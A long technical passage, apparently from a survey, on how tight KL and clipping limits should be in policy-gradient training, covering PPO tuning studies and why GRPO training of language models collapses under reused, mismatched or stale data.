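In tests with approximate values, the original conservative method learned so slowly that it did badly on a 50-state chain with rewards in only two states. The new greedy method had the best average results on both the chain and an inventory problem, and the new conservative method was competitive. So once the critic could no longer overestimate, mixing the policies cautiously brought no gain on average. Preventing overestimation can also slow learning, because learning can stall when the critic's function class contains no estimate that satisfies both rules and improves on the last one.

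### Exact advantages favour the largest step

The performance difference lemma shows why a greedy update doesn't need a limit when advantages are exact. The greedy policy's average advantage is never negative in any state, so the lemma's sum can't be negative, whichever states the new policy visits. The change in state visits, which the surrogate ignores, can affect the size of the improvement but can't make performance worse. TRPO's bound needs a large penalty because it covers all policies, including those whose average advantage is negative in some states.

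The delivery robot's large update failed for that reason, since it made the choice on the landing worse. A greedy update with exact advantages would make the robot choose the side door and the ramp every time, raising the average return from 4.05 to 10 in one step. With a KL limit of 0.01 on the choice between the two routes, it would take about 20 updates just to raise the side door's probability from 1% to 99%.

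Mirror descent, which penalises distance from the last policy, leads to the same conclusion. Its step size is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient β, so a larger step means a weaker penalty, and an infinite step gives policy iteration. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, with exact values, a geometrically growing step size shrinks the error by a constant factor per update. That factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. Growing the step size by a factor of 1/γ per update is always enough for the proof, and at γ = 0.99 this doubles the step about every 69 updates.

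Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, remove that dependence by adapting the step to the current policy. With a KL penalty, their rule makes the step proportional to −log of the best action's probability and also grows it geometrically. An agent that chooses the best action 1% of the time needs a step about 44 times as large as one that chooses it 90% of the time. The error then shrinks by a factor of γ per update, the same rate as policy iteration. They also prove that in the worst case no choice of step sizes does better early in training, and that the natural gradient needs steps of roughly the size their rule gives to match this rate.

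A fixed cap on the KL divergence per update works against this recipe because it restrains the policy most when the best action is unlikely. But nobody training a robot or a language model has exact values. If the critic again valued the robot's landing at 3 instead of 9, the greedy update would produce a policy that never takes the side door, and no later batch would contain a trip that could correct the mistake. Under a KL limit of 0.01, the same error could cut the side door's probability only from 1% to about 0.16%, and the next batch of 2,048 trips would still include about three through it.

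More data can also reduce estimation error. Johnson and colleagues keep the large, growing steps when they replace exact values with estimates, and control the error by sampling more trips for every state and action. Their method requires a simulator that can start anywhere, and the number of samples in their guarantee grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁸, a factor of 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.99. The best known lower limit on the samples any method needs grows only with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 10⁶, so a better analysis might close some of the gap. For most training, limiting the step takes much less sampling than estimating every value this accurately. More data also doesn't fix the robot's other problem, which is that changing one choice in its network disturbs another.

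### Why a ratio limit holds back unlikely actions

PPO's clipping range limits how much an action's probability can change relative to its old value. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, an action with probability 0.6 can gain 0.12 before clipping removes its gradient, while one with probability 0.2 can gain only 0.04. This favours the more likely action even when the less likely one is better.

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with three actions, which have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In the paper's simplified version of PPO, the agent samples one action per update. It raises that action's probability by 20% if the reward is positive or lowers it by 20% if the reward is negative, then splits the difference equally between the other two actions.

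The agent samples the best action with probability 0.2, and the update then raises that action's probability by 0.04, an average gain of 0.008. It samples the second-best action with probability 0.6, and the update then raises that action's probability by 0.12 and lowers the best action's by 0.06, an average loss of 0.036 for the best action. Sampling the worst action raises the best action's probability by 0.004 on average. The best action's probability therefore falls by an average of 0.024 in one update, from 0.2 to 0.176. Wang and colleagues calculate that it is about 0.001 after six updates.

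After 1,000 updates from random starting policies, three of ten PPO runs on this problem were stuck on an inferior action, as were two of ten on a similar problem with continuous actions. The paper attributes this to the fixed clipping range, because the ordinary policy gradient found the best action. The set-up also contributes, because it compares each reward with zero instead of the policy's average reward. Once the agent has almost stopped choosing the worst action, its average reward is above 0.5, so the second-best action has a negative advantage and a learner using true advantages would make it less likely.

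To remedy this, they derive each action's clipping range from a KL limit. For every sampled action, they find the highest and lowest ratios that any policy within the limit could give it, and use these as the bounds whenever the resulting range is wider than PPO's. The table shows how far one update could raise an action's probability under each kind of limit.

| Old probability | Highest new probability, ratio limit of 1.2 | Highest new probability, KL limit of 0.01 |
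|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.0105 |

Raising an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes 47 updates under the ratio limit and 11 under the KL limit. In practice the difference is smaller, because PPO's probability ratios often move well outside the clipping range.

On six simulated control tasks with ten runs each, training with the adaptive range reached a set reward in 59% to 64% of the time steps that PPO needed on Humanoid, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. It needed 79% as many steps as PPO on HalfCheetah and 13% more on Reacher. The policies stayed more random, yet their KL divergence from the old policy was similar to PPO's. Computing the ranges added about a minute to a 24-minute run. As in the Truly PPO experiments, widening PPO's range for every action did not work, and training failed on most tasks. The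 adaptive range learned faster because it put more of the same total change on unlikely actions, but the resulting high ratios make the surrogate noisier.

In the same experiments, soft actor-critic, which learns from all its stored data instead of only the latest batch, reached the set reward on Humanoid in 343,000 steps, compared with 4.65 million for the adaptive range. Discarding old batches can therefore increase the data needed far more than the choice of limit does. However, soft actor-critic was faster on only two of the six tasks and took about seven times as much computing time per step.

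### Longer steps from the same data

The KL limit imposes a minimum of 71 updates, but without a limit the policy may have to move even less per batch. Suppose one ordinary gradient step changes a Gaussian policy by a KL divergence of 0.0001, which moves the mean by 0.014 standard deviations. With one step per batch, moving the mean 10 standard deviations takes 708 batches. If the agent takes ten such steps on each batch, all in the same direction, the divergence per batch reaches 0.01 and the same move takes 71 batches. The limit stops this reuse before the data become unreliable.

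A limit also saves the time an agent would spend recovering from a collapse. Suppose doubling the distance per update cuts the number of updates needed from 71 to 36, but each longer update has some chance of sending the agent back to the start. If that chance is about 3.3%, the expected number of updates is 71 again, and at any higher chance the longer steps are slower. This calculation assumes that the agent can always start again, but some collapses are permanent. The results for Truly PPO also fit the idea that limits can save time, since it controlled the policy more tightly than PPO and usually learned faster.

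Convergence theory also seems reassuring. In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues prove that for a variant of PPO with clipping, the gap between the best policy found in T updates and the optimal one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The width of the clipping range changes only the constant in front of that rate. They explain that the range determines how many of the inner steps on each batch still have an effect, while a separate step size determines how long each step is and sets the rate.

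The result is a poor guide to practical speed, because a constant factor could still make training ten times as slow. The proof also uses an inner step size of 1/√T with a fixed number of inner steps. In a long enough run, the policy therefore changes so little per update that no ratio reaches the edge of the range, and clipping has no effect. The algorithm also differs from ordinary PPO: it first computes a target policy, then fits a very wide two-layer network to it, and it handles only a finite set of actions.

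Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, analyse PPO in a form closer to the way people use it, without requiring such wide networks. They prove that the gradient of the return approaches zero, apart from a remainder caused by biased advantage estimates. This is a weaker result because the gradient can also vanish at a poor policy, as it nearly does when the delivery robot almost never tries the short corridor. Here too the learning rate must shrink towards zero, and the clipping range appears only in constants. Neither proof covers updates long enough for the limit to hold them back, which is the case that matters most for learning speed.

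## How tight should the limit be in simulated control and games?

In experiments, very tight limits slow learning, very loose ones make performance plateau or collapse, and a fairly broad range of settings in between works about equally well. The best setting depends on the task, the amount of data per update and the length of the run.

### The original comparison

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared ten limits on seven simulated tasks, including the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d robots. For each limit, they trained three agents per task for a million steps. They averaged each agent's reward over the last 100 episodes and scaled it so that an untrained policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

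| Kind of limit | Tightest | Middle | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.76 (ε = 0.1) | 0.82 (ε = 0.2) | 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| KL penalty adjusted towards a target | 0.68 (target 0.003) | 0.74 (target 0.01) | 0.71 (target 0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.69 (β = 10) | 0.72 (β = 3), 0.71 (β = 1) | 0.62 (β = 0.3) |

Performance peaks at a middle setting in every row, but the best and worst settings in a row differ by only 0.06 to 0.12, and with three agents per task some of that may be chance. Removing the limit lowered performance far more, as the earlier figure of −0.39 shows. The table is therefore much better evidence for having a limit than for any particular value. It also covers a narrow span of settings, with the loosest clipping range only three times the tightest.

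Clipping beat both penalties here, but it doesn't always. In *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, Le, George and colleagues (2022) tuned each method separately on three small control tasks, with five runs each. On two of them, clipping and the two KL penalties scored around 250, within 16 points of each other. On the third, swinging up a pendulum, the adjusted penalty scored −148 and clipping −591, where higher is better.

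*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can reproduce the gradient of the clipped objective exactly if the penalty's coefficient varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the clipping range. The two versions had indistinguishable learning curves on five simulated control tasks.

### Larger searches

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They varied over 50 design choices, randomly sampling related ones together because the best value for one often depends on another. Clipping thresholds (ε) of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on every robot, though 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some. They recommend starting at 0.25, which gives a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.25 because they set the lower bound at 1/(1 + ε).

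Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested two objectives that don't hold the policy near the old one: the plain policy gradient, and V-trace, which reweights old data by capped probability ratios. On all five robots, both did worse than the objectives with a limit. They think this is probably because neither handles data that go off-policy during repeated passes. Adding a KL penalty or constraint on top of clipping helped only on HalfCheetah, and the gain hardly depended on how strict the constraint was. They suggest clipping had already made it redundant.

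Their score rewards fast learning over one or two million steps, so the recommendation applies to short runs.

The effect of the clipping range also varies between games. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) compares ranges of 0.1 and 0.2 on Atari and reports scores that differ by a factor of 2.7 on Beam Rider but are almost equal on Kung-Fu Master. The paper's own method, which uses a penalty instead of clipping, needed a penalty about ten times as strong on Walker2d before it matched PPO.

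A far tighter range can stall learning. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), a simulated robot had to find a given kind of object in a building. With ε = 0.2 it succeeded in 78.3% of attempts, while with ε = 0.001 learning stagnated.

### Stepping beyond the inner solution

A clipping range limits both how far the policy moves and how far the updates on one batch can drift from the data that justify them. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects. They ran PPO's updates on a batch as usual, then multiplied the resulting change in the weights by a factor σ before applying it. Ordinary PPO corresponds to σ = 1. With σ = 1.6, the weights move 60% further in a direction estimated close to the old policy, and for small updates the KL divergence is about 2.6 times as large.

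PPO was first tuned with up to 600 combinations of settings per task. Values of σ from 0.1 to 4 were then searched, and 64 agents per task were trained for the final comparison. Choosing σ separately for each task raised performance by 5% to 10% on Brax (simulated robots) and Jumanji (a collection of puzzle and planning problems). It gave no gain on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, where performance dropped quickly once σ exceeded 1.

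The best σ ranged from 0.5 to 2.3, so well-tuned PPO moved too far on some tasks and not far enough on others. No single σ gave a significant gain across a whole collection of tasks. All runs lasted ten million steps, and Tan and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink in longer runs.

### Longer runs need smaller steps

Suppose gradient descent minimises x², and each gradient carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, x covers 99% of the distance to the minimum in about 21 steps, then fluctuates at a typical distance of 0.17 from it. With a step size of 0.01, this takes about 228 steps, but x then fluctuates at a typical distance of only 0.05. The larger step therefore gives a better result in a short run, while the smaller step gets closer to the minimum in a long one.

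Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, argue that PPO behaves the same way. They treat each batch of data as producing one step, whose size depends on the proximity constraint and the number of passes over the batch, and whose noise depends on the amount of data. When they trained one policy to control 512 different simulated bodies, performance plateaued early under loose limits, while learning under tight limits was too slow to finish within the available data.

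They then changed the limit partway through training. An agent stuck on a plateau resumed learning as soon as they tightened its limit, and it eventually caught up with agents trained under the tighter limit throughout. The stuck agent's policy had still been changing a lot, but the changes no longer improved its performance. When they loosened the limit on a good agent, its performance fell to the lower plateau. This kind of plateau is therefore reversible, unlike the permanent collapses in the auction and bandit experiments.

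Beukman and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate did not fix the poor performance of agents with the loosest limit, and that roughly the same learning rate was best for every limit. Engstrom and colleagues had found that a lower rate could almost replace clipping. The two studies used different tasks and batch sizes, and Beukman and colleagues kept a weak limit even in their loosest setting.

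The limit can be looser with larger batches because their updates are less noisy. Beukman and colleagues combine batch size and divergence into one quantity, the number of data points per unit of KL divergence from the old policy. A batch of 2,048 steps with a divergence of 0.01 gives about 205,000, and making the batch ten times larger or the divergence ten times smaller would raise that to about 2 million. Final performance was poor when this quantity was very low or very high, and the best value was higher for longer runs.

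Running more copies of the simulator in parallel raises this number, because each batch grows but the limit allows about the same change per batch, so the policy moves less for each step of data. Beukman and colleagues kept the learning rate and the amount of data in each update unchanged and made more updates per batch. They tested this on Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated two-dimensional physics problems. The earlier standard setup stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies running on 128 graphics processors, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps. To save time in these runs, they had to use more data in each update and raise the learning rate.

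Other results on parallel simulation agree in part. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, also found that larger batches can raise PPO's final performance, and that adding parallel copies helps more than running each copy for longer. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw performance fall sharply on some robots as they added copies, but they kept the batch size fixed, so each copy contributed a shorter stretch of experience, and their runs were far shorter. Beukman and colleagues analyzed only tasks with frequent rewards and don't claim their analysis extends to tasks with rare rewards.

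The usual limits in current robot simulators are close to the 0.01 that TRPO used in 2015. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces a method with its own KL constraint, which had to be tightened to 0.01 for simulated humanoids, the same value PPO uses there.

The shape of the limit can matter as well as its size. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) trains policies that build each action from random noise. Its limit, called ASPO, also restricts how far the probability of bad actions can fall. Disabling ASPO lowered average returns across robots and made returns more variable. On an object-lifting task, however, networks trained from random weights seemed to learn worse with ASPO than with PPO's limit. The paper's explanation is that the restriction keeps the policy too close to its random start to build on rare successes.

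### When the network's features decay

The limits described so far apply to action probabilities. A policy network computes those probabilities from its *features*, the values in its last hidden layer, which can deteriorate even while the probabilities change slowly. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tracked the *feature rank* of PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots. Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the features. It declined in most settings. In three of the games and on three of the robots, reward collapsed when training used enough passes per batch. Using fewer passes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it in long enough runs.

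After a collapse, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive. The policy was then almost random and nearly the same in every state, and the agents did not recover.

Decayed features worsen the drift past the clipping range that Wang and colleagues found, because an update for one state then also moves the policy in others. Suppose only one feature still works, and its value is 1 in state X and 3 in state Y. The policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the first action has a positive advantage in both states. As that action's probability rises, Y reaches the ratio limit of 1.2 first and loses its gradient. The gradient from X keeps pushing the shared weights in the same direction until the ratio in X reaches 1.2. At that point the ratio in Y is 1.54 and the KL divergence there is 0.17, about 17 times TRPO's usual limit. A network with many working features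 can change its policy in X with less effect on Y.

Moalla and colleagues found the most extreme probability ratios in agents whose features had already decayed. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which poor features make clipping less effective, and the poorly limited updates then damage the features further. Their method, proximal feature optimization, penalises changes in the network's hidden layers between the old and new policies. On Phoenix and Name This Game, it kept the ratios closer to the clipping range, and no agent collapsed.

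Sharing hidden layers between the policy and the critic also helped on these two games, but it hurt on Gravitar, where rewards are rare and the critic's own features decay. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers (which keep the size of a layer's signals steady), so it isn't clear how often the problem would occur in larger modern networks.

### Reusing older batches

PPO discards each batch after a few passes. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) asked how much older data an agent can keep without weakening the guarantee. Achiam and colleagues had proved a bound that subtracts a penalty proportional to the average change in the policy. Queeney and colleagues proved that this bound still holds with data from several recent policies if the learner measures the change from the policy that collected each batch.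 The learner must also re-estimate the advantages in the older data for the latest policy.

Reusing older batches means learning from samples collected by policies further from the new one. If every update moves the policy by at most a distance D, the next policy is within D of the latest one, 2D of the one before and 3D of the one before that, so the average limit over three equally weighted batches is 2D. To keep the same worst case as PPO, each update must be half as large, so a clipping range of 0.2 becomes 0.1. For a sample from an older batch, the range is centred on the ratio of the latest policy's probability to that of the policy that collected the sample, so every sample starts in the middle of its range.

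In return, the agent can update more often. Suppose an update needs at least 2,048 steps of data, and the agent can collect them in batches of 1,024.

| | PPO | Reusing two batches | Reusing three batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New steps between updates | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Steps used in each update | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Clipping range per update | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| Sum of ranges per 2,048 new steps | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.2 |

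Reusing two batches speeds up learning by letting the policy move a third further on the same amount of new data. Reusing three improves stability by basing each update on 50% more data, while the total movement stays the same. If the batches are weighted equally, neither gain can reach a factor of two, however finely the agent divides its data.

Queeney and colleagues tested the method, GePPO, on six simulated robots for a million steps, with five runs each. Its final reward was higher than PPO's on all six, by 10% (Hopper) to 44% (Swimmer), and it reached PPO's final reward in 15% to 77% fewer steps. GePPO also adjusts its learning rate during training, so these results don't separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of reusing data. The guarantee behind the smaller range gives little protection in practice, because its constant, like the one in TRPO's bound, is impractically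 large.

### Adjusting the limit during training

The effect of a fixed setting changes as the policy narrows and its features evolve. In the GePPO experiments on Walker2d, PPO's total variation distance per update grew throughout training and ended almost 40% above the level implied by its clipping range. With a wider network, the distance grew more and PPO's reward fell over time. Several rules adjust for this drift.

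Schulman and colleagues adjust the penalty coefficient β after each batch, based on the average KL divergence. They double β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halve it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, β stays the same when the divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. The starting value of β hardly matters because β adjusts quickly. However, each adjustment only affects the next update, so an occasional update still overshoots the target.

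*Stopping early.* The agent can measure the divergence during its passes through a batch, and skip the remaining passes once it exceeds a threshold. The agent keeps the update that crossed the threshold and moves on to new data. In Spinning Up's version of PPO, the threshold is 1.5 times the target divergence, or 0.015 by default. Sun and colleagues' method stops in a similar way but uses probability ratios.

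Some methods control the size of each update by adjusting the learning rate. *P3* (2026), on robot learning, uses a target divergence of 0.02. It divides the learning rate by 1.5 when the divergence exceeds 0.04 and multiplies it by 1.5 when the divergence falls below 0.01, keeping the rate between 0.00001 and 0.01. Because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the learning rate, one correction changes it by a factor of about 2.25, which brings 0.04 down to 0.018 and 0.01 up to 0.0225, close to the target. Without this rule, some of the algorithms in the paper collapsed abruptly late in training. GePPO uses a similar rule with a target total variation distance of half the clipping range, and its reward kept rising with the wide network that destabilised PPO.

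Some implementations reduce the clipping range on a fixed schedule. PPO's original Atari experiments reduced it linearly from 0.1 to zero, and *Beyond Fixed Morphologies* (2025) lists gradual shrinking as an established option. Shrinking the range fits the evidence that late training needs smaller steps, but the schedule depends on knowing when training will end. A policy that is still poor when the range is close to zero can't improve much. Shrinking the learning rate has a similar purpose. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it helped on four of their five robots, but noticeably only on Ant, where scores rose 15%.

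*Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (Mahmoud and Kaabouch, 2026) sets the clipping range for each sample from the probability of the chosen action and the size of its advantage. This method did best on a lunar landing task, a variant that uses only the advantage did best on a two-link swinging arm, and ordinary PPO was competitive at balancing a pole. These are small tasks, and the results don't show that the added complexity helps on harder ones.

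### Signs of a limit that is too tight or too loose

Four measurements that training code commonly records help to diagnose the limit.

| | Limit probably too tight | Limit probably too loose |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per batch | Far below the target | Above the target, or rising during training |
| Share of ratios outside the clipping range | Near zero | Large, with some ratios far outside |
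| Entropy (how random the policy is) | Barely changes from the start | Falls quickly before reward has risen |
| Reward | Rises slowly and is still rising at the end | Levels off while updates stay large, or falls suddenly |

An update's KL divergence and its probability ratios are linked. If the update shifts a Gaussian policy's mean by the same number of standard deviations in every state, about 0.5% of ratios fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 at a KL divergence of 0.0025, 15% at 0.01 and 31% at 0.02. Even at 0.02, a ratio above 4 would practically never occur. When ratios that large appear beside a modest average divergence, as they did in Wang and colleagues' runs, the policy must have changed much more in some states than in others.

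No measurement is reliable alone. After the collapses that Moalla and colleagues studied, the ratios went back inside the clipping range because the network had almost stopped changing. Entropy was high, which usually indicates healthy exploration, but the policy had the same random distribution over actions in every state. Comparing action probabilities across states reveals this, as does a falling feature rank. A poor critic or a lack of exploration, rather than the limit, can also cause a flat reward with little change in the policy.

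The mid-run experiment by Beukman and colleagues suggests a more direct test when reward plateaus, which is to restart training from a saved copy of the agent with a tighter limit or a larger batch. If reward begins to rise again, the steps were too large for the data used to compute them.

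## Why does language-model training collapse without a limit?

Without a limit, training can collapse for two reasons. The model may be learning from answers that a different policy wrote, or a single update on fresh answers may be too large. Ratio clipping, the usual limit, can reduce the first risk but not the second.

### Comparing answers within a group

Each token of an answer is an action, and in most reasoning tasks the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PPO would need a critic to predict that reward from every half-written answer, and the critic is usually another large network. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one, and Shen and colleagues note that this reduces the memory training needs. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight,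 and the advantage of each answer is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token and averages over tokens and answers.

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so one correct answer in eight gets an advantage of only 0.875.

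This way of assigning credit is crude. One mistake near the end of a 2,000-token solution can make the answer wrong, and the update then lowers the probability of all 2,000 tokens, including those in the correct steps.

### Several updates per batch

Off-policy data enter language-model training in three ways, the most familiar of which is making several updates per batch. Generating the answers often takes more than 80% of the computing time (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When to Stop Reusing*), so there is a strong incentive to make more than one update per batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) gives four as a typical number. The software splits the batch into four parts and makes one update on each. Each answer is used only once, but by the second update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers.

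Miao and colleagues updated each of six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, several times on the same answers. The tasks were mathematics, web shopping, a household simulation and questions that require searching. Reward at first rose faster than when each answer was used only once, then fell sharply.

Clipping did not prevent the collapse because it does not limit the gradient from a bad action whose probability has risen. That gradient is multiplied by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The old policy gives many tokens tiny probabilities, so a token in a wrong answer can reach a ratio of 100, and a few such tokens can dominate the update.

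Without a limit, reusing each batch for several passes can make results much worse. Kaddour tested DG, a policy-gradient method that doesn't limit how far the policy moves, on reversing a sequence. The final error rate was 2.0% with one pass over each batch and 48.3% with four. Four passes were worse than one in seven of eight settings.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Most training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they run different code and add numbers in different orders. This changes the rounding errors, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The data are therefore off-policy even at the first update.

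The program that writes the answers and the one that trains the model usually give a token almost the same probability, but Yao, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that some tokens had a probability of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones they use.

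vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (2025), from the developers of a widely used answer-writing program, reports lower reward over 100 steps when the two programs' arithmetic differed than when it matched exactly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) followed the effect for longer, using VeXact, an answer-writing program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. In one comparison, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights made one update per batch, with no clipping. With the ordinary program, training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753.

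GRPO's clipping did not fix the mismatch in a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights. With VeXact, training reward stayed around 0.93. With the ordinary program, the result depended on where the old policy's probabilities came from, and reward eventually collapsed to almost zero when the training program recomputed them. Clipping then compares the new policy with the training program's version of the old one, so the ratio can be exactly 1 even if the token was sampled with a quite different probability.

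Reward fell to about 0.4 when the ratio used the answer-writing program's probabilities. The optimizer was still adjusting the training program's probabilities, and those changes did not always carry over to the answer-writing program. In the first ten steps of another run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with the noise in the gradients and so is not a fixed property of the software. It proposes cutting the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which is an early sign of trouble. Doing this stabilised training and reduced the mismatch, so although the mismatch begins with rounding, it depends partly on the size of the updates.

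### Stale answers

Answers vary a lot in length, and a system that waits for the longest one leaves expensive hardware idle. Asynchronous systems keep training while other machines generate answers, so those answers come from a policy that is several updates old.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates passed before the machines generating answers received new weights. They used GRPO with its usual clipping and no extra correction for staleness. The table shows the update at which training collapsed. Models with 1 and 3 billion weights gave identical results.

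| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

The product of the interval and the learning rate separates the stable runs from the collapsing ones. It is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ in every stable run and at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ in every collapsing run. The number of updates by which the answers lag is therefore a poor measure of staleness by itself, because the policy moves further per update when the learning rate is higher.

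Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse. Some improved for a while before losing their gains, so a setting can be unsafe even while reward is rising. Below the stability boundary, though, a lower learning rate did more than delay collapse. With new weights delivered every 32 updates, a rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, while 1 × 10⁻⁷ failed after 320. Song and colleagues ran most settings only once and could time a collapse only to the nearest delivery of weights.

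Other measurements also show that long delays are harmful. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 1 held a test score near 0.30, while a run with a lag of 8 peaked near 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that allowing older answers into training slows early learning in a model with 8 billion weights.

Short delays may do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, versus 55.6% of those one update old. The gap vanished after controlling for problem difficulty, because hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after the weights have changed. This shows that slightly stale answers are about as good as fresh ones, but not that training on them is equally safe. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) provides better evidence on safety. Its training ran for 6,000 updates at a lag of about 4, with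 one pass over each batch and a limit on the policy's change over whole answers.

### Small shifts over long answers

GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu et al., 2026) derives the exact weight, which is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to and including that one. GRPO leaves out the earlier tokens' ratios, and the bound for language models limits the resulting error.

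The product of the token ratios can move far from 1 even when each ratio stays close to 1. If each ratio is 0.999, the product after 4,000 tokens is 0.018, so the new policy is about 55 times less likely than the old one to write that text. Yet each ratio is well inside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Cai and colleagues found that during GRPO training, the ratios of single tokens stayed steady along the answer, while the products moved further from 1 at later positions.

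Tian and colleagues made 1,024 updates on each batch while training a model with 7 billion weights. With the usual clipping range, more and more tokens lost their gradient and accuracy levelled off early. Widening the range to 0 to 5 restored fast early learning, but training then collapsed.

Researchers traced the collapse to wrong answers containing a token whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its old value. Such a token does little harm itself, because its gradient shrinks with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The tokens after it can still have ordinary ratios, so GRPO keeps making large updates to a continuation that the policy would almost never reach. Removing only the unlikely tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that followed them did.

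The noise in the product of the ratios grows exponentially with the length of the answer, as it does for any importance weight, and using the raw product made training highly unstable. Cai and colleagues' method, *trajectory-aware policy optimization* (TAPO), instead uses the geometric mean of the ratios so far, which becomes less variable as the answer grows.

A fixed clipping range would therefore be too loose late in the answer or too tight early on. TAPO divides the range by roughly the square root of the token's position. In an answer of 20,000 tokens, it would allow a deviation of 0.2 at the first token, about 0.02 at token 100 and about 0.002 at token 4,000. Cai and colleagues compared four settings on mathematics, using a model with 8 billion weights and eight updates per batch.

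| Allowed deviation from 1 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No clipping | Sudden collapse |
| 0.2 at every token | KL divergence and entropy became increasingly unstable |
| 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above at every token | Entropy fell quickly and the score rose slowly |
| Shrinking from 0.2 to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above | The score rose steadily |

TAPO averaged 41.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 27.7% for GRPO. The best of the other nine methods averaged 40.5%, so TAPO's lead over it is too small to mean much.

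TAPO's clipping probably helps more than its correction does. In the example above, the exact weight is 0.018, but the geometric mean of the same ratios is 0.999, which leaves the gradient almost unchanged.

### Correction and clipping

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separated the two effects directly. A token's contribution to GRPO's gradient is

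c × r × A × ∇ log π

where r is the ratio, A is the advantage, and c is 0 if clipping removes the token and 1 otherwise. The ratio has two roles here. As a multiplier, it corrects for the difference between the old and new policies. Through c, it also determines which tokens drop out.

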